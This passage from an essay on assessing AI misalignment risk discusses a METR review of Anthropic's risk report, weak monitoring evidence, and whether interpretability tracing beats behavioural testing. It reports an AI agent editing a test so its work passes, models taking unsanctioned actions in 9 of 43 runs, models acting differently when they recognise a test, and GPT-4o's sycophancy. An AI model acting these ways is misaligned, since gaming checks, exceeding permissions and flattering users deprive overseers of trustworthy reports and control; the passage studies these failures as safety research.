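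Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments for METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that the public version leaves out also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

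The review was relatively light. The reviewers' only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that will stop holding as models become more capable. The argument will then have to rest on what a model would try to do and whether monitors would catch it, and the reviewers found the evidence on both points weak.

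None of this shows that a traced mechanism would have satisfied them. Better monitoring data or more realistic tests might have been enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the model to behave well or to do well on benchmarks. An outside reviewer would have the same difficulty with an attribution graph that only the company could reproduce.

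### Is it worth tracing whole runs?

One argument against reading a graph for each of the bug-fixing agent's steps is that it would take at least 600 hours, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The result would also describe only one of the many runs the agent could have produced from the same starting point.

The methods that have helped with agents so far, such as searching transcripts, changing a prompt, training a probe and adding a steering vector, also worked without anyone tracing a mechanism. Potts gives a similar example from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that if a career depended on assessing a model's risk, the assessment would rest on a massive amount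 of adversarial testing. Someone with 600 hours could test the agent in many more situations, or use resampling to find the few steps that matter.

The case for explaining mechanisms depends on situations that nobody can test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind adds little. A probe has the limits that the Bird Labs model illustrates, and it needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a failure nobody has seen yet. An explanation of the mechanism would show what the behaviour depends on. If the bug-fixing agent edits the test because of a comment about an old price list, the problem is confined to misleading comments. But if the cause is a state that builds up with repeated failure, the same thing could happen in tasks unrelated to invoices.

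Such a state might develop over a hundred steps, which is the best reason to study whole runs and not only the moment of harm. Each run would also take less work to analyse if the same mechanism turned up in many of them, as the tool-call vector did across different kinds of request. Potts would rely on behavioural tests for now, but recommends a serious long-term investment in interpretability because those tests will begin to fail as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. Methods that take years to develop won't be ready by then unless researchers start on them early.

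The 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5 would be a suitable trial. Researchers with access to the model could look for what distinguishes the 9 runs with unsanctioned actions from the other 34, and predict how often such actions would occur if the suspected cause were removed. They could then suppress any representation of being evaluated in the newer models and repeat the test. If the newer models still behaved well, and tests with control vectors confirmed that the suppression had worked as intended, improved training would be the better explanation.
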